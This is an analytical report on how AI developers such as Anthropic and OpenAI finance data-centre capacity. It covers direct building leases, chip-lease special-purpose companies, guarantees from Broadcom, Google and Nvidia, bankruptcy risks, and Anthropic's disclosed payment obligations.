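On 20 November Oracle announced that it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI". It called the November sale its final capital raise and dismissed in advance any media reports to the contrary. Dina (2026) notes in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* that the statement appeared one minute after US markets closed and that Oracle didn't say which reports it meant. Oracle's shares rose as much as 3.3 per cent in after-hours trading.

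Part of the funding is vendor financing, in which suppliers lend Oracle money for their equipment or let it pay later. Oracle will still owe this money, and it doesn't expect its operations to bring in more cash than it spends on equipment and buildings until the second half of its 2028 financial year (December 2027 to May 2028). For the following financial year, it is aiming for a surplus of more than $30 billion, enough to pay for its own growth.

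Those targets depend on OpenAI's payments. "Fully funded" means Oracle has arranged the money to build what it promised, but OpenAI still has to find the money to pay for it. If OpenAI can't, Oracle's shareholders and lenders will have paid for chips that have lost their main customer.

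## Campuses that developers lease directly

At Abilene, Oracle has a 15-year lease with the landlord, and OpenAI pays Oracle only for computing. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic signed 20-year leases without a cloud company in between. Under an approach it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips and has contractors run them in buildings dedicated to its work. Forlini reports that Anthropic expects this approach to account for a growing share of its compute investment.

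Very little of the capacity is running yet.

| Campus | Developer | Landlord | IT power | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and New York | Anthropic | Unpublished (Fluidstack is the building partner) | Unpublished | One Anthropic Direct facility is running, probably here |
| Hawesville, Kentucky | Anthropic | TeraWulf | 401 MW | Signed, with the first capacity due in late 2027 |
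| Theseus sites | Anthropic | Macquarie funds and GIC | Unpublished | Announced, with no sites named |
| Pike County, Ohio | OpenAI | SB Energy | About 8 GW | Signed, with the first 800 MW due in 2028 |

### What a developer gains by holding the lease

At New Carlisle, Anthropic uses chips that Amazon designed and installed. A developer that leases a building can usually install any chips that suit the building's power and cooling, and can choose them later. According to its prospectus, Anthropic commits to buildings before chips because buildings take longer to get and cost less.

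This flexibility matters to Anthropic because its mix of chips is changing. 22V Research (2026) expects Nvidia's share of Anthropic's fleet to peak in 2027 and chips from Broadcom to make up more than 70 per cent of it by the end of the decade.

The developer also decides how to allocate the machines. Amazon or Google can't take them back for their own products, and those companies learn less about what the developer is doing. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers could "gain insight" into its business and its need for compute. A landlord that supplies only power and cooling can see how much electricity its tenant uses, but not which jobs are running.

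Developers mostly hand the right to operate the site to someone else. Anthropic's partners find the property and the power, and they manage the data centres afterwards. Staffing a site costs little compared with the rent. OpenAI expects its Ohio campus to have 2,500 permanent jobs, or about one for every three megawatts. Even at $200,000 a job, that would be roughly $60,000 per megawatt each year, while TeraWulf's rent averages $2.4 million. The hard part of staffing is probably finding people who can keep a very large cluster running, which cloud companies have been doing for years.

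### Anthropic's sites with Fluidstack

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in data centres with Fluidstack, starting in Texas and New York (Anthropic, 2025). It was the first big construction project Anthropic had taken on directly instead of through its cloud partners, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025). At Epoch AI's average cost per gigawatt, including chips, $50 billion would pay for about 1.3 GW. The sites were due to open throughout 2026, and Global Data Center Hub confirms that Anthropic's first direct facility began operating that year.

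Anthropic's prospectus names Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services, but Fluidstack is also a tenant at some sites. It has a 25-year lease on a 168 MW campus at Abernathy, Texas, and rents space at TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus in New York, according to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*. ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $19 млрд на аренду у TeraWulf ЦОД Jusitified Data* (2026) reports that Google's TPUs for Anthropic will go into buildings owned by TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, with Fluidstack running them. Cipher, now called Cipher Digital, recorded its first data centre lease revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026), so it has probably begun handing over space to tenants.

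Anthropic's announcement didn't give addresses for its Texas and New York sites, which may overlap with these. Where Fluidstack holds the lease, Anthropic is as exposed to a missed rent payment as the developer at Millbrook is.

### The Kentucky lease and Theseus

In Kentucky, Anthropic is TeraWulf's direct tenant. TeraWulf bought a former aluminium smelter at Hawesville in February 2026 for $200 million and a small stake for the seller. About five months later, it announced that Anthropic had leased 401 MW there for 20 years, with two five-year extension options. TeraWulf expects the lease to bring in $19 billion over that initial term.

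The smelter used to draw about 480 MW around the clock, so it already had a substation and several high-voltage lines, which saves years of waiting for a grid connection. With Nvidia's GB200 systems, 401 MW would provide about 485,000 H100-equivalents, or 40 per cent of the total compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

TeraWulf expects to deliver the first part in the second half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028. Anthropic starts paying rent on each part when it is delivered, so a delay would cost TeraWulf income and leave Anthropic short of compute. The project could well be delayed, because TeraWulf is small for a project of this size. *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026) reports revenue of $76.2 million for the third quarter of 2026. At Epoch AI's usual price for land and buildings, the Kentucky campus would cost about $4.8 billion, or 16 years of TeraWulf's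 revenue at its third-quarter rate. *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases* (Moadel, 2026) reports that TeraWulf was still presenting its financing and construction plans in November, when Google guaranteed Anthropic's rent.

Theseus Infrastructure, which will build and run data centres for Anthropic alone, is at an earlier stage. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, notes that the August announcement gave no sites, sizes, sums or dates. The main difference from TeraWulf is that Macquarie's funds and GIC have much more money to build with. GIC also co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic, so it will be both a shareholder and a landlord. If Anthropic got into trouble, GIC could lose both rent and the value of its shares.

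### OpenAI's lease in Ohio

OpenAI's lease in Pike County, Ohio, is far larger than Anthropic's in Kentucky. OpenAI (2026) announced in August that SB Energy, a SoftBank group company, would build, own and operate a campus there and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. News reports usually put its size at 10 gigawatts (GW), while OpenAI's figure is about 8 GW of IT power. The two figures are compatible if the larger one includes cooling and other overheads. Eight gigawatts is roughly ten times the IT power of Abilene and four times what OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

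The site is a former uranium plant, and the US Department of Energy controls part of the land. SB Energy can supply the first 800 MW in 2028, largely through the local utility's existing equipment. The other 90 per cent of the campus's capacity depends on new power plants and transmission lines. CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants* reports up to 10 GW of planned generation, including 9.2 GW from natural gas. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that SB Energy plans to spend $33 billion on a power plant and $4.2 billion on the transmission lines.

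Building the power supply and the data centre at the same time avoids a long wait for the grid, as Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* explains. But a delay to the power plants or lines would also delay the computing. Although the 8 GW has a tenant, it is best treated as planned capacity for now, because construction is due to last until 2032 and, according to OpenAI, depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing.

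OpenAI will pay only for finished capacity. The rent isn't public, but at TeraWulf's average price, renting the full campus would cost about $19 billion a year excluding chips, well above OpenAI's 2025 revenue. OpenAI expects to pay out of future revenue and money from investors.

OpenAI gave up its choice of chips at the Ohio campus, which will hold only Nvidia hardware. Nvidia is supporting the financing of the first 4.25 GW. OpenAI will need another site for the AMD chips it has agreed to buy. It hasn't said whether the restriction lasts for all 20 years. If it does, OpenAI will be tied to Nvidia there until around 2050, even if another company's chips become cheaper or faster. But because OpenAI has its own lease, it won't have to compete with a cloud company's other customers for the space.

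### What the price per megawatt includes

Anthropic also rents complete computing services from neoclouds, and these cost several times as much per megawatt as a building. Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, cites a CNBC report that Anthropic will pay Nscale $45 billion over six years for 460 MW of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in West Virginia. Nscale, a London company that began as part of a bitcoin miner, wouldn't confirm the details. The service should start at the end of 2027.

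To compare the contracts, we can divide each total by the megawatts and the years.

| Contract | Total | Power | Years | Price per megawatt-year | Chips included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeraWulf, Kentucky | $19 billion | 401 MW | 20 | $2.4 million | No |
| Fluidstack's lease at Abernathy | $9.5 billion | 168 MW | 25 | $2.3 million | No |
| Nscale, West Virginia | $45 billion | 460 MW | 6 | $16.3 million | Yes |
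| Volta, Norway | $10 billion | 133 MW | 6 | $12.5 million | Yes |

The rents in the two building leases are close to each other and to the $2 million that 22V Research gives for a powered shell. Both are averages, and rents like these usually rise every year. If TeraWulf's rent rose by 3 per cent a year, for example, Anthropic would pay about $1.8 million per megawatt in the first full year and $3.1 million in the last.

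Nscale's price is about seven times TeraWulf's, mostly because of the chips. Epoch AI puts the average cost of servers and network equipment at $26 million per megawatt. Paying that off over six years at 9 per cent interest, the rate on Broadcom's loan to Anthropic, would cost $5.8 million a year. Electricity, which TeraWulf's rent probably excludes, would add about $0.6 million at $60 per megawatt-hour, including cooling. With $2.4 million for the building, the total is $8.8 million per megawatt a year.

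That leaves $7.5 million a year to explain. Vera Rubin systems probably cost more per megawatt than Epoch AI's average, which reflects older chips. The rest would cover staff, repairs, the risk that machines sit idle, and Nscale's profit, which could be large because AI computing is scarce.

Anthropic's deal with Volta, which Forkast reported, might help separate these. Volta will also supply Vera Rubin chips for six years, but at $12.5 million per megawatt-year, $3.8 million less than Nscale. Cheap Norwegian hydropower can't explain the difference, since even free electricity would save only about $0.6 million. Either Nscale is charging much more for a similar service, or the companies count megawatts differently. If Volta's 133 MW included cooling and other overheads and Nscale's 460 MW didn't, the two prices could be almost the same.

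22V Research argues that Anthropic could keep more of the profit by renting powered shells directly. That is plausible, but the saving would be far less than the full $14 million gap, because Anthropic would still pay for chips, power and operators. It would save only Nscale's profit, and it would take on some of the risks that Nscale charges for.

### Twenty years of rent, five years of chips

The Kentucky lease has a low annual price but runs for 20 years, so Anthropic owes TeraWulf about $47 million per megawatt in total, nearly half of the $98 million per megawatt it would owe Nscale. After six years, Anthropic could stop using Nscale's old chips, but it would still owe 14 years of rent in Kentucky.

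Anthropic's leases on equipment from Broadcom run for five years, according to Global Data Center Hub. Over 20 years, a building could therefore hold four generations of chips. At Epoch AI's average price, filling the Kentucky campus once would cost $10.4 billion, and filling it four times about $42 billion, more than twice the rent. Newer chips may also need more cooling or heavier power equipment than the building was designed for.

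Oracle carries the risk of this mismatch at Abilene, but a developer that leases directly carries it itself. The arrangement benefits Anthropic if it still needs the space in the 2040s, because it will then have a site with power and a choice of new chips. If demand falls, or if the same computing fits into far fewer megawatts, Anthropic will be paying for space it doesn't need.

Anthropic is taking on this risk very quickly. It filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in October and amended it in November. Global Data Center Hub found in the prospectus that Anthropic's signed leases that had not yet begun rose from $50.2 billion at the end of 2025 to $321.4 billion at the end of June 2026. The June total probably excludes the TeraWulf lease, which TeraWulf announced in July.

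Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the same six months, which is 0.15 per cent of the new total. At Epoch AI's average cost, that would build a campus of about 13 MW. It is also about 1 per cent of the $50 billion that Anthropic said it would invest with Fluidstack, so landlords and chip owners presumably spend most of that $50 billion first, and Anthropic repays them through rent.

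The $321.4 billion can't be converted precisely into capacity because it covers leases of different kinds and lengths. It would rent 6.8 GW of empty buildings for 20 years at TeraWulf's price, or 3.3 GW with chips for six years at Nscale's. Either would be far more than the 1.4 GW or so that Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The leases start between 2026 and 2028, so the company's low capital spending is a poor guide to how fast it plans to grow.

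### Anthropic's gas generators

Anthropic has also bought some power equipment itself. *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company is paying OnePWR Solutions, a Texas supplier, $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of gas generators. That is seven times Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of the year. The Financial Times, which identified Anthropic as the buyer, called it the largest direct investment in power generation equipment by an AI company.

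The generators are due within two years. OnePWR had ordered them from Caterpillar, and Anthropic took over the orders, along with the engineering and construction capabilities needed to install them. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that generators, turbines and transformers can take years to get, so it was partly buying OnePWR's place in the delivery queue.

Allowing for cooling, 1.7 GW could support 1.2 to 1.4 GW of IT power, about as much as Anthropic's total capacity at the end of 2025. The real figure would be lower, because a site that runs on its own generators needs spares to cover repairs and breakdowns. The price is $2 million per megawatt, a modest addition to the $12 million per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates for land, buildings and utility works.

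Anthropic can decide which of its sites get the generators first, and it could partner with a landlord that has land and a gas pipeline but no grid connection. In Ohio, by contrast, SB Energy will build the power plant and OpenAI will be the tenant.

Anthropic had already accepted much of the financial risk of power generation before it bought any generators. Under some of its 20-year power and data centre contracts, it pays the full cost of fuel with no upper limit, Global Data Center Hub reports. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data centre company's power purchases, and promised to cover any increases in consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause. Owning generators still leaves Anthropic exposed to fuel risk. It told investors that it expects more competition for gas and pipeline capacity in places that allow on-site generation, as other data centre operators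 also turn to gas.

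## Guarantees and single-purpose companies that carry the debt

A landlord can borrow against a 20-year lease only if lenders believe that the tenant will still be paying near the end of it. Global Data Center Hub notes that other companies rely on Anthropic's promise to pay when they finance its capacity. Anthropic is about five years old, so it has a short track record. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), it had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced its $50 billion plan with Fluidstack.

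The credit rating agency KBRA rated Anthropic BB+ in June 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Offers Blackstone Over 10% Yield on a Junk-Rated Chip Deal* (2026). That is one step below investment grade, and many bond funds can't buy debt rated that low.

US bankruptcy law further weakens a long lease as security. A bankrupt tenant can give up a building, and the landlord's claim for future rent is then limited to one year's rent or 15 per cent of what remains, whichever is greater, up to a maximum of three years' rent. If Anthropic went bankrupt five years into its Kentucky lease and gave up the building, about $14 billion would remain unpaid at the average rent. TeraWulf could claim only about $2.1 billion, and would have to share whatever money was left with Anthropic's other unsecured creditors.

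A guarantee closes this gap. A stronger company promises to pay if the developer doesn't, so lenders lose money only if both fail. The guarantor doesn't have to put up cash at the start, and courts have mostly held that the limit on a landlord's claim doesn't protect a solvent guarantor. When TeraWulf disclosed the Kentucky lease in July, it said the rent was "expected to be supported by an investment-grade credit" without naming one (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*). Google filled that role in November.

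### The company that owns Anthropic's chips

The largest guarantees for Anthropic cover chips. In June 2026 Broadcom (2026) announced the AI XPV Platform, which it set up with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to pay for its customers' AI hardware. The first deal provides more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs for Anthropic at Fluidstack's sites.

In the arrangement Epoch AI describes, Anthropic commits to lease the TPU systems for five years. Backed by that commitment, a special-purpose company borrows $34.5 billion from investors, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic. It uses Anthropic's payments to pay the interest and repay the debt. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the debt never gets far ahead of the equipment that secures it.

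The special-purpose company owns the chips. Apollo holds its equity, which is reportedly only about $800 million, or roughly 2 per cent of the cost. Keeping the racks, the lease and the debt in one company protects the lenders, because if Broadcom or Anthropic got into financial trouble, their other creditors would normally have no claim on the racks.

| Who provides the money | Amount | Return | Broadcom's support | Order of repayment |
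|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 lenders | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
| A2 lenders | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B lenders | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |
| Shareholders | About $0.8 billion | Whatever is left | No | Last |

The B lenders accepted Anthropic's risk without a guarantee because they earn 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. On $24 billion, that difference would come to $660 million a year. Broadcom's support could save at most that much on the A2 debt, since the B lenders also charge extra for ranking behind the A2 lenders in repayment. Communications Today reported that investors other than Apollo and Blackstone bought roughly half of the debt.

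The loans belong to the special-purpose company, but Anthropic's balance sheet should still show a large lease liability as the racks come into use. Cape Fear Advisors explain that accounting rules require a tenant to record both its right to use leased equipment and the payments it owes. Accounts that describe the arrangement as keeping the hardware entirely off Anthropic's balance sheet are therefore only partly right.

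### Whether $71 billion counts one deal twice

*Anthropic SPVs Stack $71 Billion in Chip-Lease Debt in 60 Days* (Park, August 2026) added a $36 billion deal to the $35 billion deal from June. This looks like double counting, because some accounts had put the June deal at $36 billion. For example, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives that figure for a loan with the same three groups of lenders.

鲍's *黑石拟牵头360亿美元融资，Anthropic与谷歌的资金闭环再扩一环* relayed a Bloomberg report of 4 August that Blackstone had begun approaching investors about a second deal, worth at least $36 billion, and distinguished it from the package of two months earlier. Park mistakenly counted early talks as money that Anthropic had already secured.

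Later in August, Dina (2026) reported in *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* that the sum under discussion had grown to more than $60 billion, for Anthropic and others. By October the package was for about 1.5 GW of TPUs, according to Chang's *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return* (2026). The lenders committed $63 billion on 26 October, Broadcom announced in *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). A newly formed special-purpose company will buy the equipment, with deliveries starting in 2027.

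The August proposal was probably an early version of this deal, because Blackstone was leading the talks and the money was for the same kind of chips. If so, the two deals total $97.5 billion, which is more than Park's figure, although only about $35 billion of it was committed when Park wrote.

Under the October terms, Broadcom supports only the senior debt, about $43.5 billion, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. That leaves $19.5 billion, or 31 per cent of the total, without its support, compared with 13 per cent in June. Anthropic offered Blackstone a total return of more than 10 per cent, probably on this riskier part, compared with 8.5 per cent for the B lenders in June. Investors were willing to take more than four times as much of Anthropic's risk directly as in June, but for a higher return.

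### Google's guarantees of data centre rent

Epoch AI found that five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to construct the buildings for the racks from the June deal. Each owns one site and leases it to Fluidstack, which provides the space to Anthropic.

| Site | Sponsor | IT power | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
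| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.3 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |

At River Bend and Meridian Arc, the debt per megawatt exceeds Epoch AI's average site cost of $12 million per megawatt. Either these sites cost more than average or lenders are financing nearly all of the cost.

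Google protects the lenders against part of their losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. The terms vary by site. At Lake Mariner, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or pay a termination fee that goes towards the debt. TeraWulf announced in August 2025 that Google would support about $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations and would receive warrants that could bring its stake in TeraWulf to about 14 per cent. The warrants work as a fee for the guarantee and are worth more if the project succeeds.

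Google's $3.2 billion guarantee matches the project's debt but is less than the rent Fluidstack will owe over the whole lease. This suggests that the guarantee is mainly meant to ensure the lenders are repaid, and that TeraWulf bears the risk to its own profit.

Google's support begins only when each lease begins. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings. That may be why the debt carries 7.75 per cent interest, two percentage points more than the A2-rated debt on the chips.

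### Nvidia in Ohio and Meta in Louisiana

Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus is larger than any of these. In July 2026 the two companies were discussing support for a $250 billion loan, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026). The loan would have covered OpenAI's lease and some construction costs but not the chips. The guarantee they signed in August is for up to $105 billion and supports the first 4.25 GW, about half the campus.

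At Epoch AI's average prices, the land and buildings for 4.25 GW would cost $51 billion. Renting them for 20 years at TeraWulf's price would cost about $200 billion. Nvidia's limit falls between the two, so it probably covers the construction debt and several years of rent, but not the whole lease. Filling the buildings once with servers and network equipment would cost Nvidia's customers about $110 billion, roughly the amount Nvidia is risking. Nvidia will be the only chip supplier.

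In October 2025 Meta announced a joint venture for Hyperion, its campus in Louisiana. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80 per cent of the venture and Meta owns the rest. The buildings and long-lasting equipment will cost about $27 billion. Meta leases the campus, but the first term is four years, much shorter than the life of the debt.

Meta can keep the option to leave early because it gave the lenders a residual value guarantee, which covers the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta may have to make up the difference, up to a cap. For example, if the agreed amount were $20 billion and the campus were worth $14 billion, Meta could owe $6 billion. Meta's credit is strong enough that it needs no outside guarantor.

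Broadcom also calls its October promise "residual value support". Chips lose value much faster than buildings, so a promise about their value is close to a promise to repay the senior debt.

### What happens if Anthropic stops paying

Broadcom's quarterly report for June 2026 discloses the main terms of its first guarantee. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Broadcom could owe up to $29 billion if Anthropic defaults, and could then take over the lease or sell the racks. Broadcom's exposure rises as racks arrive and falls as Anthropic pays.

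The repayment schedule isn't public, so this example uses invented balances. Suppose Anthropic defaults when the special-purpose company still owes $20 billion to the A1 and A2 lenders and $4.5 billion to the B lenders, and Broadcom chooses to sell the racks.

| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | B lenders receive | B lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22 billion | Nothing | $2 billion | $2.5 billion |
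| $15 billion | $5 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion |
| $5 billion | $15 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion |

The A1 and A2 lenders get all their money back in each case. Broadcom's loss depends on the resale price, and nobody has published an estimate of that. The price could be very low, because few companies have the software and staff to run TPUs at this scale, and Anthropic would be most likely to default when demand for AI was weak.

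Broadcom might therefore prefer to take over the lease. It would make the remaining payments and could let another company use the racks. Broadcom isn't a cloud provider, so it would need a partner, and the obvious one is Google, which designed the chips. Google might already be involved, because if Anthropic stopped paying Fluidstack for space, Fluidstack would probably miss its own rent, and Google's guarantees would take effect too. Google could then hold the leases on the buildings while Broadcom held the lease on the chips inside them.

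### What bankruptcy law lets the developer keep

Neither company could count on getting the machines quickly. If Anthropic filed for Chapter 11, the US procedure for reorganising a company's debts, creditors would have to stop trying to seize property in its possession. A clause that ends a lease because the tenant has gone bankrupt generally has no effect, but a lease that the owner properly ended before the filing usually cannot be revived.

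Anthropic could then choose which leases to keep. To keep one, it would have to make up the missed payments and show that it could pay in future. Giving one up would count as a breach of contract and leave the owner with a claim for damages. For a building, Anthropic would have 120 days to decide, or 210 with the court's permission, and longer only if the landlord agreed. For chips, it could normally wait until the court approved its reorganisation plan, but it would have to resume payments after 60 days.

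It could sell a lease to another company that could show it would pay, usually despite a clause forbidding the sale. A building with cheap rent and a grid connection might attract several bidders, including Anthropic's rivals.

A developer trying to survive would probably keep its best machines, since it couldn't earn revenue without them, and give up the leases that cost more than they were worth. Guarantors would tend to end up with those leases.

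Another problem is that a court might treat the five-year chip leases as secured loans. US commercial law does this when the tenant can't cancel the lease and it lasts for the equipment's whole useful life, and five years is close to the useful life of an AI chip. Anthropic would then in effect have bought the racks with borrowed money, and it could try to keep them by repaying only their current value. The rest of the debt would become an unsecured claim. This is an inference from the length of the leases, and the contracts may include terms that prevent it.

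Fluidstack could also fail even if Anthropic paid on time. If Fluidstack then gave up the main lease, Anthropic could lose its space unless it had a separate agreement with the landlord. If Google took over the lease instead, Anthropic could probably stay, but its landlord would be one of its main competitors.

### The guarantors' dormant claim on compute

Some guarantors do hold a dormant claim on the compute they support, but the evidence for it varies.

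| Guarantor and equipment | Limit of the promise | What the guarantor could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, June chips | $29 billion | The lease on more than 1 GW of TPUs |
| Google, Lake Mariner | About $3.2 billion | Fluidstack's lease on the buildings |
| Broadcom, October chips | About $43.5 billion | Unpublished, but probably similar to June |
| Nvidia, Ohio | $105 billion | Unpublished |
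| Meta, Hyperion | Unpublished | Nothing, since Meta is already the tenant |

The June chips alone would draw most of the power that Anthropic had available at the end of 2025. A default could therefore give a chip supplier or a rival enough compute for a frontier developer, without anyone building a new data centre. But as long as Anthropic pays, the disclosed terms don't let Broadcom or Google decide what runs on the machines.

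A guarantor could still use the claim as leverage before taking anything over. If Anthropic were close to missing a payment, it would have to negotiate with companies that could end up with its chips and buildings. Broadcom could also receive more interest as a penalty. Rijo found that the notes Broadcom accepts in place of rent carry 13 per cent interest instead of 9 per cent if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period". On $10 billion of notes, that would add $400 million a year.

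### Whether the guarantees can keep growing

Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Investors had provided nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's chips and buildings, much of it arranged before the company's revenue took off. That timing is clearer for the $15.2 billion of building debt than for the chip debt. The chip deal closed in June, when Anthropic's annualised revenue had already passed $47 billion, although talks had started earlier. The October deal was nearly twice as large, which supports Epoch AI's conclusion, but its higher return suggests that lenders were becoming harder to persuade.

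The Bank of England was more worried about what would happen if the loans went bad. In November 2026 it warned that AI financing was becoming more complex and less transparent, which makes stress in one part of the system more likely to spread (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). Both conclusions can be true, because borrowing is often easiest shortly before lenders discover that they have misjudged the risk.

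An investor would need filings from several companies to understand the loan in the June deal, although every company appears to have followed the disclosure rules. Trade publications described the limit on Broadcom's guarantee as undisclosed, but Cape Fear Advisors found it in Broadcom's quarterly report, in a note that calls Anthropic only "a customer". Google includes its TPU hardware contracts in a $462.3 billion total for its cloud business, without naming the customers.

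The risk is also concentrated in Broadcom, which supports up to $72.5 billion of the $97.5 billion in the two chip deals. If demand for AI fell sharply, Broadcom could have to pay on its guarantees while its own sales and the price of used chips were falling. Anthropic's notes could add up to $42 billion to Broadcom's exposure, though they may cover some of the same equipment. Broadcom made the two chip deals within five months. The rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that several such deals in a short period would increase the risk, KSL reported.

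Losses could also reach ordinary savers. Apollo owns Athene, a retirement insurer that probably holds some of the June debt, and Blackstone invested through its credit and insurance business. Insurers usually hold such debt for years, which makes a rush to sell less likely. But they may be slow to recognise losses on equipment that has no established resale market.

Broadcom says the platform is designed to support more than 20 GW of computing by 2028, for customers including Anthropic and OpenAI. Its guarantees so far come to roughly $29 billion per gigawatt. On the same terms, 20 GW would require about $580 billion of guarantees, or nine times Broadcom's revenue in its 2025 financial year. Repayments on the early deals would reduce that total, but not by nearly enough. Developers may therefore run out of strong guarantors before they run out of lenders. Reaching 20 GW would require more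 companies with excellent credit to offer guarantees, or investors to take much more of the developers' risk directly, as they began to do in October.

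## Payment obligations and rights to leave

A guarantor's risk depends on what the developer has firmly promised to pay. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It must pay $70.7 billion of that in the 12 months after September 2026. Some of the rest depends on suppliers raising money and finishing sites, and Anthropic has the right to cancel some of it.

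### What Anthropic has promised its largest suppliers

Anthropic's contracts with the three big cloud companies are take-or-pay, so it owes a minimum sum whether or not it uses the capacity. Under the Google and Amazon contracts, if Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it pays the difference, which Sean calls a true-up. For example, if it bought only $90 billion of Amazon's computing by 2036, it would owe Amazon another $20 billion and get nothing in return.

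Suppliers install capacity over months or years, so contracts often start with a ramp-up period, when the customer pays less. Delivery conditions protect the customer if the supplier falls behind. A termination right lets one or both sides end the contract early, usually after an initial period and with some months' notice.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Average per year | Paying less or leaving |
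|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 – July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 – April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Anthropic pays any shortfall, and can leave only if Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 – June 2033 | $6.7 billion | Anthropic can leave if Microsoft breaches the contract, and can cancel capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
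| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 – 2029 | $37 billion at the full rate | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

At its full rate, the SpaceX contract costs more per year than the average annual minimums for the three cloud companies combined. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that the SpaceX contract is also the only one that Anthropic can end on 90 days' notice.

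### How much of the $900.9 billion is firm

Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its obligations before the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. After the $70.7 billion in the first year, the obligations would average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030 and $30 billion a year after that.

Cape Fear Advisors found that $213.8 billion, nearly a quarter of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic reported in an earlier amendment, is subject to termination rights or unmet conditions. For example, Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to find financing, and $34.9 billion of the commitment to Lambda ends if Lambda can't secure a lease on its building. AMD's contract depends partly on AMD and Anthropic agreeing on prices and financing.

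Most of these conditions concern the supplier's ability to deliver, so Anthropic can't use them to leave whenever it likes. If a supplier fails to deliver, Anthropic owes less but also gets less compute. Only $4.3 billion of the conditional payments fall in the first 12 months, so Anthropic's near-term obligations are much firmer.

That small figure also suggests that the $900.9 billion leaves out most of the SpaceX contract. SpaceX's fees would pass $4.3 billion in less than two months, so they can't all be in the conditional part. Cape Fear Advisors attribute another $45.8 billion of the first year's payments to longer-term commitments. The remaining $20 billion or so is roughly what Anthropic would owe SpaceX if it gave notice as early as possible, so Anthropic has probably counted only the SpaceX fees it can't avoid.

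The total also leaves out Google chips for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic expects to cost between $125 billion and $150 billion. Including them would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

### Why other totals are in circulation

Journalists have published several lower totals, mostly from earlier drafts or from only some of the contracts.

| Total | What it probably counts |
|---|---|
| $475 billion | Cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda |
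| $518 billion | Minimum infrastructure spending over ten years, from a draft filing in September |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of signed contracts, plus the Google chips for 2028 to 2031 |
| $630–637 billion | The six cloud suppliers, plus chip leases from Broadcom |
| $750–800 billion | The six cloud suppliers, Broadcom's leases and the later Google chips |
| $900.9 billion | All firm and conditional purchase and lease obligations, without the later Google chips |

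The $475 billion figure comes from *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) adds up seven contracts, including equipment leases, and gets $630 billion, of which 70 per cent is non-cancellable. The $155 billion difference is close to the $160 billion or more that Parekh gives for Broadcom's chips. The $637 billion figure is harder to trace, but it would match the total for the same seven contracts if Broadcom's were worth $162 billion.

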